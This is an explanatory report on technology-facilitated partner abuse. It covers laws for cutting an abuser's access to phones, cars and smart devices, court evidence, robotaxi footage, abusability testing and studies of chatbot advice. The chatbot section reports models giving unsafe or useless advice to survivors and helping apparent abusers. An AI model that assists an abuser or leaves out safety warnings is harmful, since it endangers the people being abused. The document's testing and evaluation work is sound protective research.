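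A trusted contact is a person the company may alert if an adult user's conversations suggest that she is in danger. The user names the contact in advance, and many people would name their partner. If Nadia chose Tom when their relationship was happier and forgot about it, the chatbot company could tell him that she is in crisis when she is least able to deal with him. The company could reduce this risk by asking her every few months whether he is still the right person, and by letting her replace him without notifying him. In the alert, the company should say only that she may need support, without revealing what she wrote.

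## Cutting off access and keeping evidence

When a woman learns that her former partner can still unlock her front door from his phone, she needs the company to remove his access and not to warn him before she is safe. She may also need proof of what he did, because a court will ask for it. Meeting one of these needs often makes it harder to meet another.

### How removal can destroy the proof

A factory reset would remove Tom's access to Nadia's smart lock, but it might also erase the only record of the nights he unlocked her door.

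Blocking a harasser has a similar drawback. Stephenson, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Evidence of Technology-Facilitated Abuse in Wisconsin*, quote a worker at a restraining-order clinic who called the choice a "catch 22". A woman who blocks her ex has no new messages to show a judge, but if she doesn't, the judge may ask why someone so upset didn't block him.

She can also lose evidence by waiting, because some companies delete their records quickly. In the San Francisco Tesla case, a manager said that records of remote access were available for only seven days. In Wisconsin, a restraining order hearing takes place about two weeks after filing. A record made the day she filed and kept for only seven days would be gone about a week before the hearing, unless she had copied it.

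It is usually best to copy the logs and plan for the abuser's reaction before cutting off his access. Someone in immediate danger shouldn't stay to take screenshots. Stephenson and colleagues warn that an abuser who notices the user saving his messages may retaliate. Photographing the screen with a friend's phone is safer because it leaves no trace in an account he can open.

Companies could avoid most of this conflict by saving a copy of the access log whenever they remove someone's access. The copy should include only that person's actions, since otherwise someone could request it to find out when a lodger comes and goes. None of the laws below seems to require companies to save such a copy.

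### Three American laws

The U.S. Safe Connections Act of 2022 covers shared phone plans. California's SB 1394 (2024) covers connected cars, and its SB 50 (2025) covers other connected devices. All three laws are in force, although California has postponed part of the car law.

| | Safe Connections Act | SB 1394, as amended | SB 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Lines on a shared phone plan | Apps that locate or control a car | Internet-connected devices and their accounts |
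| Who can ask | An adult survivor, or an adult caring for one | Anyone with legal possession of the car | A survivor, carer or representative |
| Proof of abuse | Yes | No | Yes |
| Proof of possession | No | Yes | Yes, and possession must be exclusive |
| Deadline | Two business days | Two business days | Two business days |
| Main exceptions | Business plans | Rental cars, vehicles rated above 6,000 pounds | Devices over ten years old or no longer supported |

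The deadline starts only when the company has a complete request. If Nadia sends everything on a Friday evening, Tom may keep his access until the end of Tuesday. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1394* (2024), an analysis of the car bill, raised the concern that two business days is too long for someone who needs the car to escape.

### Phone lines

The federal law would have helped the survivor whose phone company refused to change her account because it was in her husband's name. She can now have either her own line or his moved off the plan. According to the FCC's *Processing of separation of lines from a shared mobile service contract*, the company must follow her choice, and no conviction is required. Phone companies have had to follow these rules since 15 July 2024.

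AT&T's *Understanding the Safe Connections Act* (2024) explains that phone companies won't contact the account holder beforehand, but he will get an alert when her line is separated. He would probably notice the missing line on his next bill anyway, but the alert reaches him immediately, so she needs to be somewhere safe before the line is separated.

An abuser who reads a survivor's email could also find out what she is doing from the company's reply. Boost Mobile's *Safe Connections Act Public Notice* sensibly asks for an address that has no connection to the abuser.

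Under the FCC's (2023) rules, phone companies must leave calls and texts to listed hotlines off the logs that customers can see, but keep them in internal records. When the line-separation rules took effect, this requirement was still on hold until a database of the hotlines' numbers was ready, according to the FCC. Smart-home companies could likewise hide from Tom that Nadia had checked the access log, but keep the record so that a court could see it.

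Police also need a court order to get information about a survivor's request to separate their phone line from an abuser's, according to *FCC Implements Safe Connections Act to Support Survivors of Domestic Violence* by EPIC, a US privacy group. This protects survivors whose abuser is a police officer or has friends in the police.

Evidence on compliance is mixed. *Disconnecting from Danger*, an investigation by the Utah broadcaster KSL, reported that major phone companies were failing to follow the law. Verizon replied that it had successfully handled more than 1,000 requests and trained its staff to process them. That is a small number for a company with tens of millions of customers, so many survivors may not know they can ask, or may give up before they finish. The figure also doesn't show how many requests Verizon turned down.

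### Cars

Under the car law, a driver sends the carmaker her vehicle identification number and proof of legal possession, such as a title or a court order awarding her the car. In the current text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 719* (2026), a court order for sole possession overrides a title in both names. The carmaker can't charge her or ask the account holder to agree. Christine Dowdall had a court order giving her sole use of her Mercedes, but the carmaker's staff told her that her husband was the customer. Under this rule, they would have had to cut off his access.

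She wouldn't have had to prove abuse, which makes the process quicker and less painful. But a car title also counts as proof, so a man with the car in his own name could use the same form to cut off his wife. A similar New York law also requires a statement that the requester is a victim of domestic violence, according to the law firm Barack Ferrazzano. That might deter some abusers, though others would lie.

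California law also calls for a switch inside the car that lets drivers turn off location access without alerting the account holder. This would help someone who has to leave that night and can't wait two business days. Carmakers originally had until 1 July 2026 to add the switch to existing cars that could take the software. They said they couldn't do it in time, and the governor signed an amendment, SB 719, the day before the deadline.

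| Model year | New deadline for the in-car switch |
|---|---|
| 2027 and older | 1 July 2027, unless technologically infeasible |
| 2028 to 2030 | As soon as practicable after sale, unless technologically infeasible |
| 2031 onwards | Every car with location access |

The carmakers' case for a delay was partly persuasive. They explain in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 719* (2026) that development starts almost a decade before a model goes on sale, and that a rushed update could damage safety features. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Automakers Warn Vehicle Sales in California at Risk* (2026) adds that carmakers have already set up the online request process. This is the industry's own account, and it omits how many people have used the process and how long they waited.

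The bill weakens one victim safety requirement, although its author wrote that it "does not remove any". The 2024 law would have made cars show the driver when somebody outside the car had accessed its services or location. From model year 2031, cars will only have to show whether location access is switched on, so a driver will be able to see that her ex could be checking her location, but not whether he has.

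SB 719 also limits the law to vehicles with a maximum loaded weight of 6,000 pounds. This excludes many large family SUVs and pickups, although the committee described it as an exemption for commercial vehicles. Because the limit is in the chapter's definition of "vehicle", drivers of these heavier vehicles appear to lose both the switch and the right to request removal.

### Speakers, cameras and locks

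California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Local News Matters. It requires the survivor to name the devices and the person whose access she wants removed. She must also prove the abuse with a protective order, a police report or a signed statement from a professional such as a social worker, and provide a document showing that she alone has legal possession or control of the device.

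The second requirement will exclude many people. If Nadia's court order tells Tom to stay away but doesn't mention the flat or its contents, a company may decide the order isn't enough. A woman who still lives with her partner can hardly show exclusive possession, and neither can a domestic worker whose employer owns the cameras. But without this requirement, a man could use a false accusation to take over the cameras in his wife's new home.

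Once the company has the papers, it can end the abuser's access itself or tell the survivor how to reset the device. Amazon's *California Device Protection Request* lists both responses. The reset must work without a password for anyone next to the device, but it doesn't help a woman who has fled to a shelter and left the speaker behind. It may also erase logs she could use as evidence. The law would protect people better if companies could offer a reset only when they couldn't end the abuser's access themselves, and had to warn the survivor about the logs first.

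SB 50 handles secrecy better than the phone law because it bars the company from telling the abuser that his access has ended. The company must also dispose of the survivor's documents within 90 days, though it can keep a record that she met the conditions. This rule doesn't cover the device's logs, which the company might delete much sooner.

A company that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation for each device. That is very little for a company like Amazon, but a survivor who sues and wins also recovers her lawyer's fees, which may make it easier to find a lawyer. An abuser who keeps using his access after the company has cut it off can face the same penalty. There don't seem to be published figures on how many requests companies have received under SB 50. Amazon's page shows that it has a process, but not how well the process works.

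SB 50 also leaves two gaps. First, it exempts any company covered by the car law, which would include a maker of heavy pickups that also makes lighter cars. Read literally, neither law then gives the pickup's driver a right to have her ex's access cut off. Second, it is limited to connected devices and their associated accounts, so it probably covers the account behind a smart speaker but not a chatbot that Nadia uses only in a browser.

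### Outside California

Most Americans live in states without a law like SB 50. The Safe Vehicle Access for Survivors Act, a bill in Congress, would extend protections like those in the car law to every state. The carmakers' alliance supports the bill.

Britain and Australia don't seem to have direct equivalents of the California laws either. Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 bans easily guessed default passwords on smart devices, which helps against strangers but not against a harasser who has a valid login. A British court can order a harasser to stop, but the order doesn't bind the company that runs the account. In 2025, Australia's communications regulator made a standard requiring phone companies to support customers who experience domestic violence, but it doesn't cover cameras or cars.

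### What courts accept as proof

A survivor often needs a court order before she can use these laws, and she needs evidence to get the order. Stephenson and colleagues studied this process in Wisconsin through nine interviews and three focus groups with 19 people who help survivors in court, including advocates, lawyers, a police officer and a judge. They asked what evidence people bring, how they collect it and what makes it effective. They coded the transcripts for common themes and found 25 obstacles, from noticing the abuse to getting a judge to act on it.

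Harassing messages are the easiest abuse to prove. Screenshots and photos came up in all 12 sessions, and one advocate recalled a case with 91 calls and texts in 48 hours that nobody could dispute. Surveillance is much harder to prove because it leaves few traces. Another participant had never seen a client who had documents showing that someone had taken over her accounts.

Survivors can often prove only that the abuser was able to watch them, for example with a screenshot showing his phone on their account. The change to California's dashboard notice matters because it leaves drivers with the same problem. They could have photographed a notice that somebody had just checked the car's location, but the changed notice shows that sharing is on, which proves only that the abuser could have checked.

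Even a record of tracking may not prove who did it or why. In one Wisconsin case, a parent who shared custody of a child accused the other parent of hiding an AirTag in the boot of the accuser's car. The accused parent planned to argue that it had been in the child's backpack and must have fallen out. Wisconsin sometimes allows parents to track their own children, so that explanation could have made illegal tracking of the other parent look like an accidental result of legally tracking the child.

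Abusers also forge evidence. One brought an edited printout of his text messages to court. The survivor had the real messages, but the judge couldn't tell which version was true and refused the restraining order. Although she only had to show that her account was more likely true than not, a forger can prevent that just by creating enough doubt about both versions.

Records from the company could settle such disputes. One survivor got her carmaker to confirm that her abuser had set up alerts on her car's location. But companies often resist subpoenas for their records, and a survivor needs some evidence before she can seek one. Many people asking for restraining orders have no lawyer, and two weeks is very little time to get records from a technology company.

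Stephenson and colleagues want companies to keep detailed activity logs that are easy to find. A location-sharing app, for instance, could record each time someone looks at the map. They warn that people can fake logs fairly easily, and that the logs could become a means of surveillance. A company could make its logs harder to fake with a digital signature, which would let a court detect any later change but wouldn't prove that the phone's owner was the one holding it.

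Better logs also won't help if nobody reads them. One participant had heard judges say that they had only 30 minutes, and that they might have looked at the evidence if they'd had all morning. Another described a family who brought videos on a CD, as a court-appointed representative had told them to, but the judge had no CD player. So a company that produces a log for court should probably put the important entries on one printed page, with names, times and actions in plain words.

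None of the 19 volunteers in the Wisconsin study had seen a court case about smart-home abuse, although one had a client whose partner had spied on her with cameras at home. The client had moved out about a year earlier, and her only evidence was her own testimony. Such cases can succeed, as the protection order over Alexa's Drop In feature in Washington state shows. The study can't establish how often they fail, because it covers one state and relies on the memories of volunteers, most of them white women, rather than on court files or interviews with survivors.

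### Who can see a robotaxi's video

A threatened robotaxi passenger has a different problem. The car has probably filmed everything, but the company controls the video. After young men chased Stephanie's Waymo in 2024, the 911 dispatcher asked for their number plate. Stephanie hadn't caught it, so she asked Waymo for the footage, and the company declined. Waymo also refused Sherman Watson's request after two men smashed up his robotaxi in May 2026. Barmann writes that the company told Watson he had no proper legal justification for the request.

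Waymo told The Washington Post in 2024 that it responds to "lawful investigative requests", which usually means requests from the police or a court. Watson couldn't get the police to make one. They had classified the attack as "malicious mischief", which treats it as damage to property, in this case Waymo's. According to Barmann, the police couldn't seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo, which had refused to give Watson the video, wanted to press charges.

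The classification leaves out what happened to Watson. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026) records that he reported a possible cut from the glass and sought therapy. If the police had treated the attack as an assault or a threat, Watson would have been the victim, and Waymo's wishes should have mattered much less. The seriousness of the charge may also have mattered, because California mostly reserves search warrants for felonies, and malicious mischief can be a lesser offence.

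Watson could try suing the attackers and asking a court to order Waymo to produce the video. But he would have to pay for a lawsuit against two men he may not be able to name without the video. Waymo could end the impasse at any time by pressing charges or voluntarily giving the police the footage.

The company has good reasons not to give video to everyone who asks. Its cars film thousands of people who never agreed to it, including people walking into clinics and shelters. A man who claims that another driver threatened him may really want the number plate of a woman who is avoiding him. The account owner may also not be the passenger. If Nadia rode on Tom's account, footage from the trip could show him where she got out and who met her.

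Giving the police video whenever they ask would create another risk by turning a fleet of taxis into a surveillance network. To get a warrant, officers must tell a judge which crime they are investigating and what they expect to find. That protection is worth keeping for requests about strangers on the street, but it makes less sense when a passenger reports an attack on herself and wants the police to see the video.

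Waymo could treat those cases differently without giving passengers the video. When a passenger reports a threat, the company could save the footage from those few minutes so that routine deletion doesn't destroy it. If the passenger then files a police report, Waymo could send the clip directly to the officer on the case. This would have worked for Stephanie, since only the police needed the number plate. A man who invented a threat to find somebody wouldn't see the clip, because it would go only to the officer.

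This still depends on an officer taking the report seriously. Passengers who can safely film an attack are better off with their own video. Elliot had his own recording of the man at his window, so he didn't need Waymo's permission to use it. The San Francisco police confirmed that they were investigating.

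## How services are tested for use against their users

**Abusability testing** means checking how a person could use a product to harm others when it works as designed. Companies can find many of these problems this way before they sell a product. An early use of the term was in *Abusability Testing* (Soltani, 2019), a conference talk by a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission.

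Companies have long used security testing to find ways to break a product's rules, and usability testing to check whether people can use it easily. Usability testers assume that those people mean well. A smart lock can pass both kinds of test even if a man could use it to frighten his former partner.

| Kind of test | What the tester asks | Result when an ex opens the door with his own login |
|---|---|---|
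| Security | Can anyone open it without permission? | Pass, because he has permission |
| Usability | Can people open it quickly? | Pass, because it took him four seconds |
| Abusability | Can he use it to frighten the person inside? | Fail |

Many security teams use a checklist called STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. If Tom reads the log on Nadia's lock to see when she gets home, his behavior is hard to place in any of these categories, because he is signed in as himself and uses only the permissions the company gave him. Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025) point out in *Threat Me Right* that such tools cover threats to a system, while abuse between people threatens its users. Their own checklist, HARMS, covers harassment, access and infiltration, restriction, manipulation, and surveillance, which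 clearly includes Tom's reading of the log.

### Going through a lock as a hostile insider

To test a smart lock, the tester first lists everyone who can affect it, including guests, people on the home Wi-Fi and anyone who might pick up an unlocked phone. She then imagines that one of them wants to hurt another. For each thing that person could do, she checks whether the target would notice and could undo it. The designers change what they can, and she runs the test again.

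The threat model that Slupska and Tanczer published in 2021 structures this process around four questions from a 2014 handbook by the security engineer Adam Shostack: what is the company building, what can go wrong, what should it do about that, and did it do a decent job? To answer the second question, they drew five common threats from earlier research on abuse. Here they are, applied to Nadia's lock.

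| Threat | Example |
|---|---|
| Ownership-based access | Tom removes her account |
| Account or device compromise | He pressures her into telling him her password |
| Harmful messages | He keeps trying the door with an unapproved phone, and each attempt sends her an alert |
| Exposure of information | He threatens to tell her family when she comes home |
| Gaslighting | He unlocks the door just before she arrives |

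The alerts are easy to overlook because a designer would have added them to protect Nadia. Slupska and Tanczer also describe an abuser who bluffs. If Tom once had Nadia's phone for a few minutes, he can make her believe he has far more access than he does. Testing the software won't reveal a flaw in this case, but a clear list of who has access would let her check.

Companies usually respond to a threat by reducing it, passing the cost to someone else, such as an insurer, or accepting it. Slupska and Tanczer complain that companies tend to measure harm in money and struggle to count fear or lost sleep. Accepting a risk is reasonable for someone who will bear the loss, but here the company would be accepting it on behalf of Nadia, who may never have bought the lock.

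The team should repeat the test for different stages of a relationship. Slupska and Tanczer cite research that divides abuse into phases of physical control, escape and life apart. A message on the hallway screen that someone has opened the access log is useful once Tom has left, but while he still lives there, it alerts him that Nadia is checking up on him. *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* says that many published recommendations contradict each other because they don't account for such phases.

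List Apart's *Design for Safety* advises teams to begin with harm that people have already reported from similar products. In *Abuse Vectors*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues did this on a large scale by systematically searching Google for pages about abuse through smart devices, and identified 32 devices. Their method finds only abuse that somebody has noticed and written about, so the resulting list is a useful place to start but may not be complete.

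Slupska and Tanczer acknowledge that they studied only one hypothetical lock, without the speaker or camera it might be connected to, and that they relied on interviews and similar research because good statistics didn't exist. They suggest that security professionals could refine the model by playing the role of the abuser.

### What people find when they try

In *Spy-oT*, Turk and Hutchings (2025) gave 25 people smart devices and asked them to look for ways to misuse the devices. The participants explained their thinking aloud as they worked, 16 in one two-hour session and nine in another.

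| How they looked for misuse | As a first approach | At any stage |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the app or screen | 23 | 40 |
| Handling the device | 19 | 31 |
| Starting from an idea and testing it | 3 | 12 |

People started with an idea in only three of the 45 first approaches (about 7%). They mostly discovered what they could do by pressing buttons. Some proposed technical attacks, but most of these wouldn't have worked. One person wanted to send malware through a charging port that carried no data. Another suggested an electromagnetic pulse, which the researchers dismissed as something from a movie.

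Turk and Hutchings conclude that the UI-bound adversary, an abuser limited to a product's ordinary controls, also gets his ideas from those controls. They call him a "functionality-enabled" adversary. This is a good reason to have testers use the real product, since a team that only discusses it may miss abuses that someone using it would quickly find. Turk and Hutchings most want companies to redesign access control and logging.

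Brown, Harkin and Tanczer used abusability testing on common smart devices. According to eSafety, such testing has covered both setup and use. Setup matters because it is when one person becomes the account owner, but it is easy to leave out because testers often receive a device that already works. The researchers found that the web pages and apps for managing devices often had weak security, so someone could secretly change who had access and read sensitive data such as locations.

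eSafety adds that many devices don't show when their sensors are on. It wants companies to design the fixes together with people who have experienced abuse, and to consult widely in the industry so that small firms can afford them too.

### Rating the risks

A company with a long list of possible abuses needs to decide which to address first. In *Threat Modeling for Intimate Partner Abuse*, Galperin asks how likely a threat is and how bad the consequences would be. Teams often score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. In the table below, the scores for an invented smart lock depend heavily on who the attacker is.

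| What happens | Stranger (likelihood × impact) | Ex with an owner's login (likelihood × impact) |
|---|---|---|
| He opens the door at night | 1 × 5 = 5 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| He reads when she comes and goes | 1 × 3 = 3 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| He removes her from the account | 1 × 2 = 2 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| He breaks the lock with a tool | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

A smart lock company that planned for attacks by a user's ex-partner would work on remote opening and the log first, rather than spending its money on stronger metal as it would if it considered only strangers. Some of the impact scores would also rise, because a burglar could use the log to learn when the flat is empty, while a jealous ex could use it to learn that the user spent the night somewhere else.

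The likelihood rises because a valid login removes the steps at which an attack could fail. Suppose a million homes have this lock, and strangers try to get into 10,000 of the accounts each year. If one in 100 gets the password, and one in 20 of those also gets past the code sent to the owner's phone, one attempt in 2,000 succeeds and five homes are affected. Now suppose that in 1,000 homes a former partner still has a login and is willing to misuse it. These former partners have no security steps to get past, so all 1,000 homes are affected.

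If the company makes passwords ten times harder to steal, the number of homes strangers access falls from five a year to one every two years, but the other 1,000 homes are no safer. A yearly reminder to check who has access would protect more homes, even if only a third of the residents in those 1,000 homes acted on it. Some of them would need a safety plan before removing anyone's access.

In the example, misuse by former partners was 200 times as common as break-ins by strangers, but its score was only four times as high (20 versus 5). The scores help a team decide what to work on first, but they are too crude to be read as measurements. Ease of attack is also only one part of likelihood. The Gemini ratings, for example, did not count how many people would want to try an attack.

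Surveys can help with the missing part. *Characterizing Everyday Misuse of Smart Home Devices* describes two surveys, of 100 and 483 people, about misuse by friends, relatives and partners. The first covered misuse that people had committed as well as misuse they had suffered, which is useful because victims don't always notice it. But surveys of this size are too small to detect rare abuse reliably. If one home in 1,000 had a problem, as in the lock example, a random sample of 483 homes would have about a 62% chance of including no cases.

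After a redesign, the team has to score the lock again, and it is easy to overrate the improvement. A switch inside the door that turns off remote opening might reduce the likelihood of a night-time visit from 4 to 1, but the likelihood stays at 4 for anyone who doesn't find the switch. An abusability test therefore also needs a usability test, preferably with people who are tired and frightened.

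### How good is a chatbot's advice?

Someone who suspects that her ex is watching her through a device may well ask a chatbot what to do. Two studies published in 2026 tested the answers.

| | Prakash and colleagues | Meiklejohn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 193 on abuse by partners | 450 on privacy, safety and security, 50 of them on harassment |
| Models | 4 | 18 |
| Judges | Two researchers, plus 114 survivors | An AI model using experts' marking schemes |
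| Main result | 86% of rated answers had a fault | Average score of 82% |

In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots built for victims of partner violence, Ruth and Aimee, on questions from research papers, Reddit and Quora. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth. The researchers rated 268 answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, and judged 54% of GPT-4o's answers and 74% of Aimee's unsafe.

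Most of the safety problems were missing warnings. Chatbots failed 80 times to mention that changing a setting or removing access could make the abuser more dangerous. Other advice was useless. The chatbots recommended a VPN, which hides a person's internet address, 21 times against spyware, hijacked accounts or online harassment, although a VPN does nothing about software that is already on the phone.

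The survivors each rated five answers on how confident they would feel following them and how hard they would be to follow. Aimee scored best on both, despite having the most unsafe answers. This is worrying because a woman choosing between chatbots would probably pick the one she found easiest to follow. Ruth scored worst, partly because its answers were long. When someone asked for urgent help with a husband who was spying on them, it gave a 692-word answer.

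These results call for caution because the researchers' agreement check is weak evidence that they spotted errors consistently. Before dividing up the work, both rated the same 30 answers and judged all of them completely accurate. Yet they later found accuracy problems in at least 44% of every model's answers. At that rate, the chance of 30 accurate answers in a row is about 1 in 36 million, so either the sample was unusual or the raters became stricter. Their agreement on safety and completeness was good.

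The other problem is that the researchers wrote their prompts to skip the questions that the specialist chatbots, Ruth and Aimee, sometimes asked the user first. This gave all four models the same test. But a counsellor would also start with questions, since the right advice depends on whether the woman still lives with the man harassing her. Ruth and Aimee may do better in a real conversation than they did in the test.

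The chatbots also answered some questions that seemed to come from abusers. Ruth and Aimee helped with two-thirds of them. This is a bad result for products made for victims, though it is apparently based on only six questions.

For *HelpBench*, Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) rewrote real Reddit posts as questions and wrote a marking scheme for each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then marked 40,500 answers. Its marks matched experts' marks closely on facts (a correlation of 0.96) and less closely on tone and clarity (0.78). All but one of the researchers work at Google, but OpenAI's GPT 5.0 scored highest, at 87%, so there is no obvious sign that the marking favoured Gemini models.

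An average score of 82% and a fault in 86% of answers can both be true because HelpBench gives partial credit. It also gives points for leaving out false statements. One published marking scheme, for a question about the privacy tool Tor, has 13 points for correct facts and 8 for avoiding errors, so a blank answer would score 8 out of 21, or 38%, on that part of the marking.

Partial credit can hide an answer's most important omission. When asked about removing spyware, most models gave technical steps without warning that sudden removal might provoke violence. If that warning were worth 3 points out of 20, an otherwise perfect answer would score 85%, which is above average. The low scores are therefore more informative than the mean. Across all models, 14% of answers scored below 65%, and the share ranged from 7% for GPT 5.0 to 36% for Qwen 3. One model told someone hiding from an abuser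 to go to a shop in disguise, because "abusers rarely go to stores midday".

Newer models were not reliably better. Scores mostly changed by between −3 and +2 points from one version of a model to the next, although Qwen's rose by 16. Companies have since released stronger models, which may give better advice, but general progress is not enough reason to assume that they do.

Neither study followed anyone who acted on the advice. Bailo, Carsana and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence*, looked for such evidence and found 27 relevant sources. None had tested a tool within a working support service, and few tracked whether anyone came to harm. They also note that a tool that gives good answers can be unsafe if it leaves a trace the abuser can find.

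### Staging a threat to a robotaxi

Engineers already test self-driving cars against difficult pedestrians in simulation. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* (2026) uses "adversarial" to describe a pedestrian whose movements make a collision hard to avoid. Because the aim is traffic safety, a car passes if it hits no one, even if it stops for a harasser and stays there for ten minutes.

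The street studies with a driver dressed as a car seat came closer to the problem, but they recorded what passers-by happened to do to a car and did not test ways to help a passenger. Waymo's safety plan describes measures against hostile people, but California approved the plan without requiring proof that the measures work.

A company could test such measures on a closed track, with an actor blocking the car and a volunteer in the back seat who knows that the threat is staged. The car would not need to drive at anybody. The company could measure how soon support answers and how quickly the car leaves once the way is clear, and check whether the volunteer can find the horn and whether staff give the police the right location. Such a test might catch faults like the one in Amina V.'s car, which stayed where it was after the men had moved.

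### Staged abuse and real abuse

Actors and volunteers test a service for about two hours, but a former partner may have months, know his target well and care enough to keep trying. Tests are therefore much better at proving that a weakness exists, which takes only one success, than at proving that none does.

Even when staged attempts are realistic, a test in which they all fail does not rule out successful attacks. If testers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of attempts. At that rate, if 1,000 former partners each tried once, about ten would succeed. Real attackers would also learn from their failures.

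Survivors know things that actors don't, but taking part in tests can hurt them. Prakash and colleagues did not ask survivors to discuss their own situations with the chatbots, to avoid retraumatising them, and screened the answers before showing them to anyone. An abuser might also find the invitation in a participant's email or the payment in a joint bank account. Testing with survivors who have left is usually safer, though it reveals less about living with an abuser. Advocates who have supported many people can provide some of that missing knowledge without putting anyone at new risk.

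Companies can't rely on ordinary volunteers to raise the problem. None of the smart-home owners interviewed for *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (2018) mentioned abuse by someone in the household. The researchers warned against being reassured by this, because people at risk are less likely to volunteer for such studies.

Answering Shostack's fourth question, whether the company did a decent job, requires evidence from after the sale. In *Security Through Care*, Slupska (2021) recommends monitoring products for abuse to check the threat model against what happens. A lock company could count requests to remove a former partner, see how many came from people who had never known he had access, and compare the reasons for the requests with its original list. If a quarter of the complaints involved something that wasn't on the list, the test missed that problem even if the lock scored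 well.

A small number of complaints would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the lock is safe, that victims blame faulty batteries, or that nobody can find the complaint form. To tell these explanations apart, the company would have to privately ask each person in a random sample of residents whether they recognise everyone who has opened their door in the past month.
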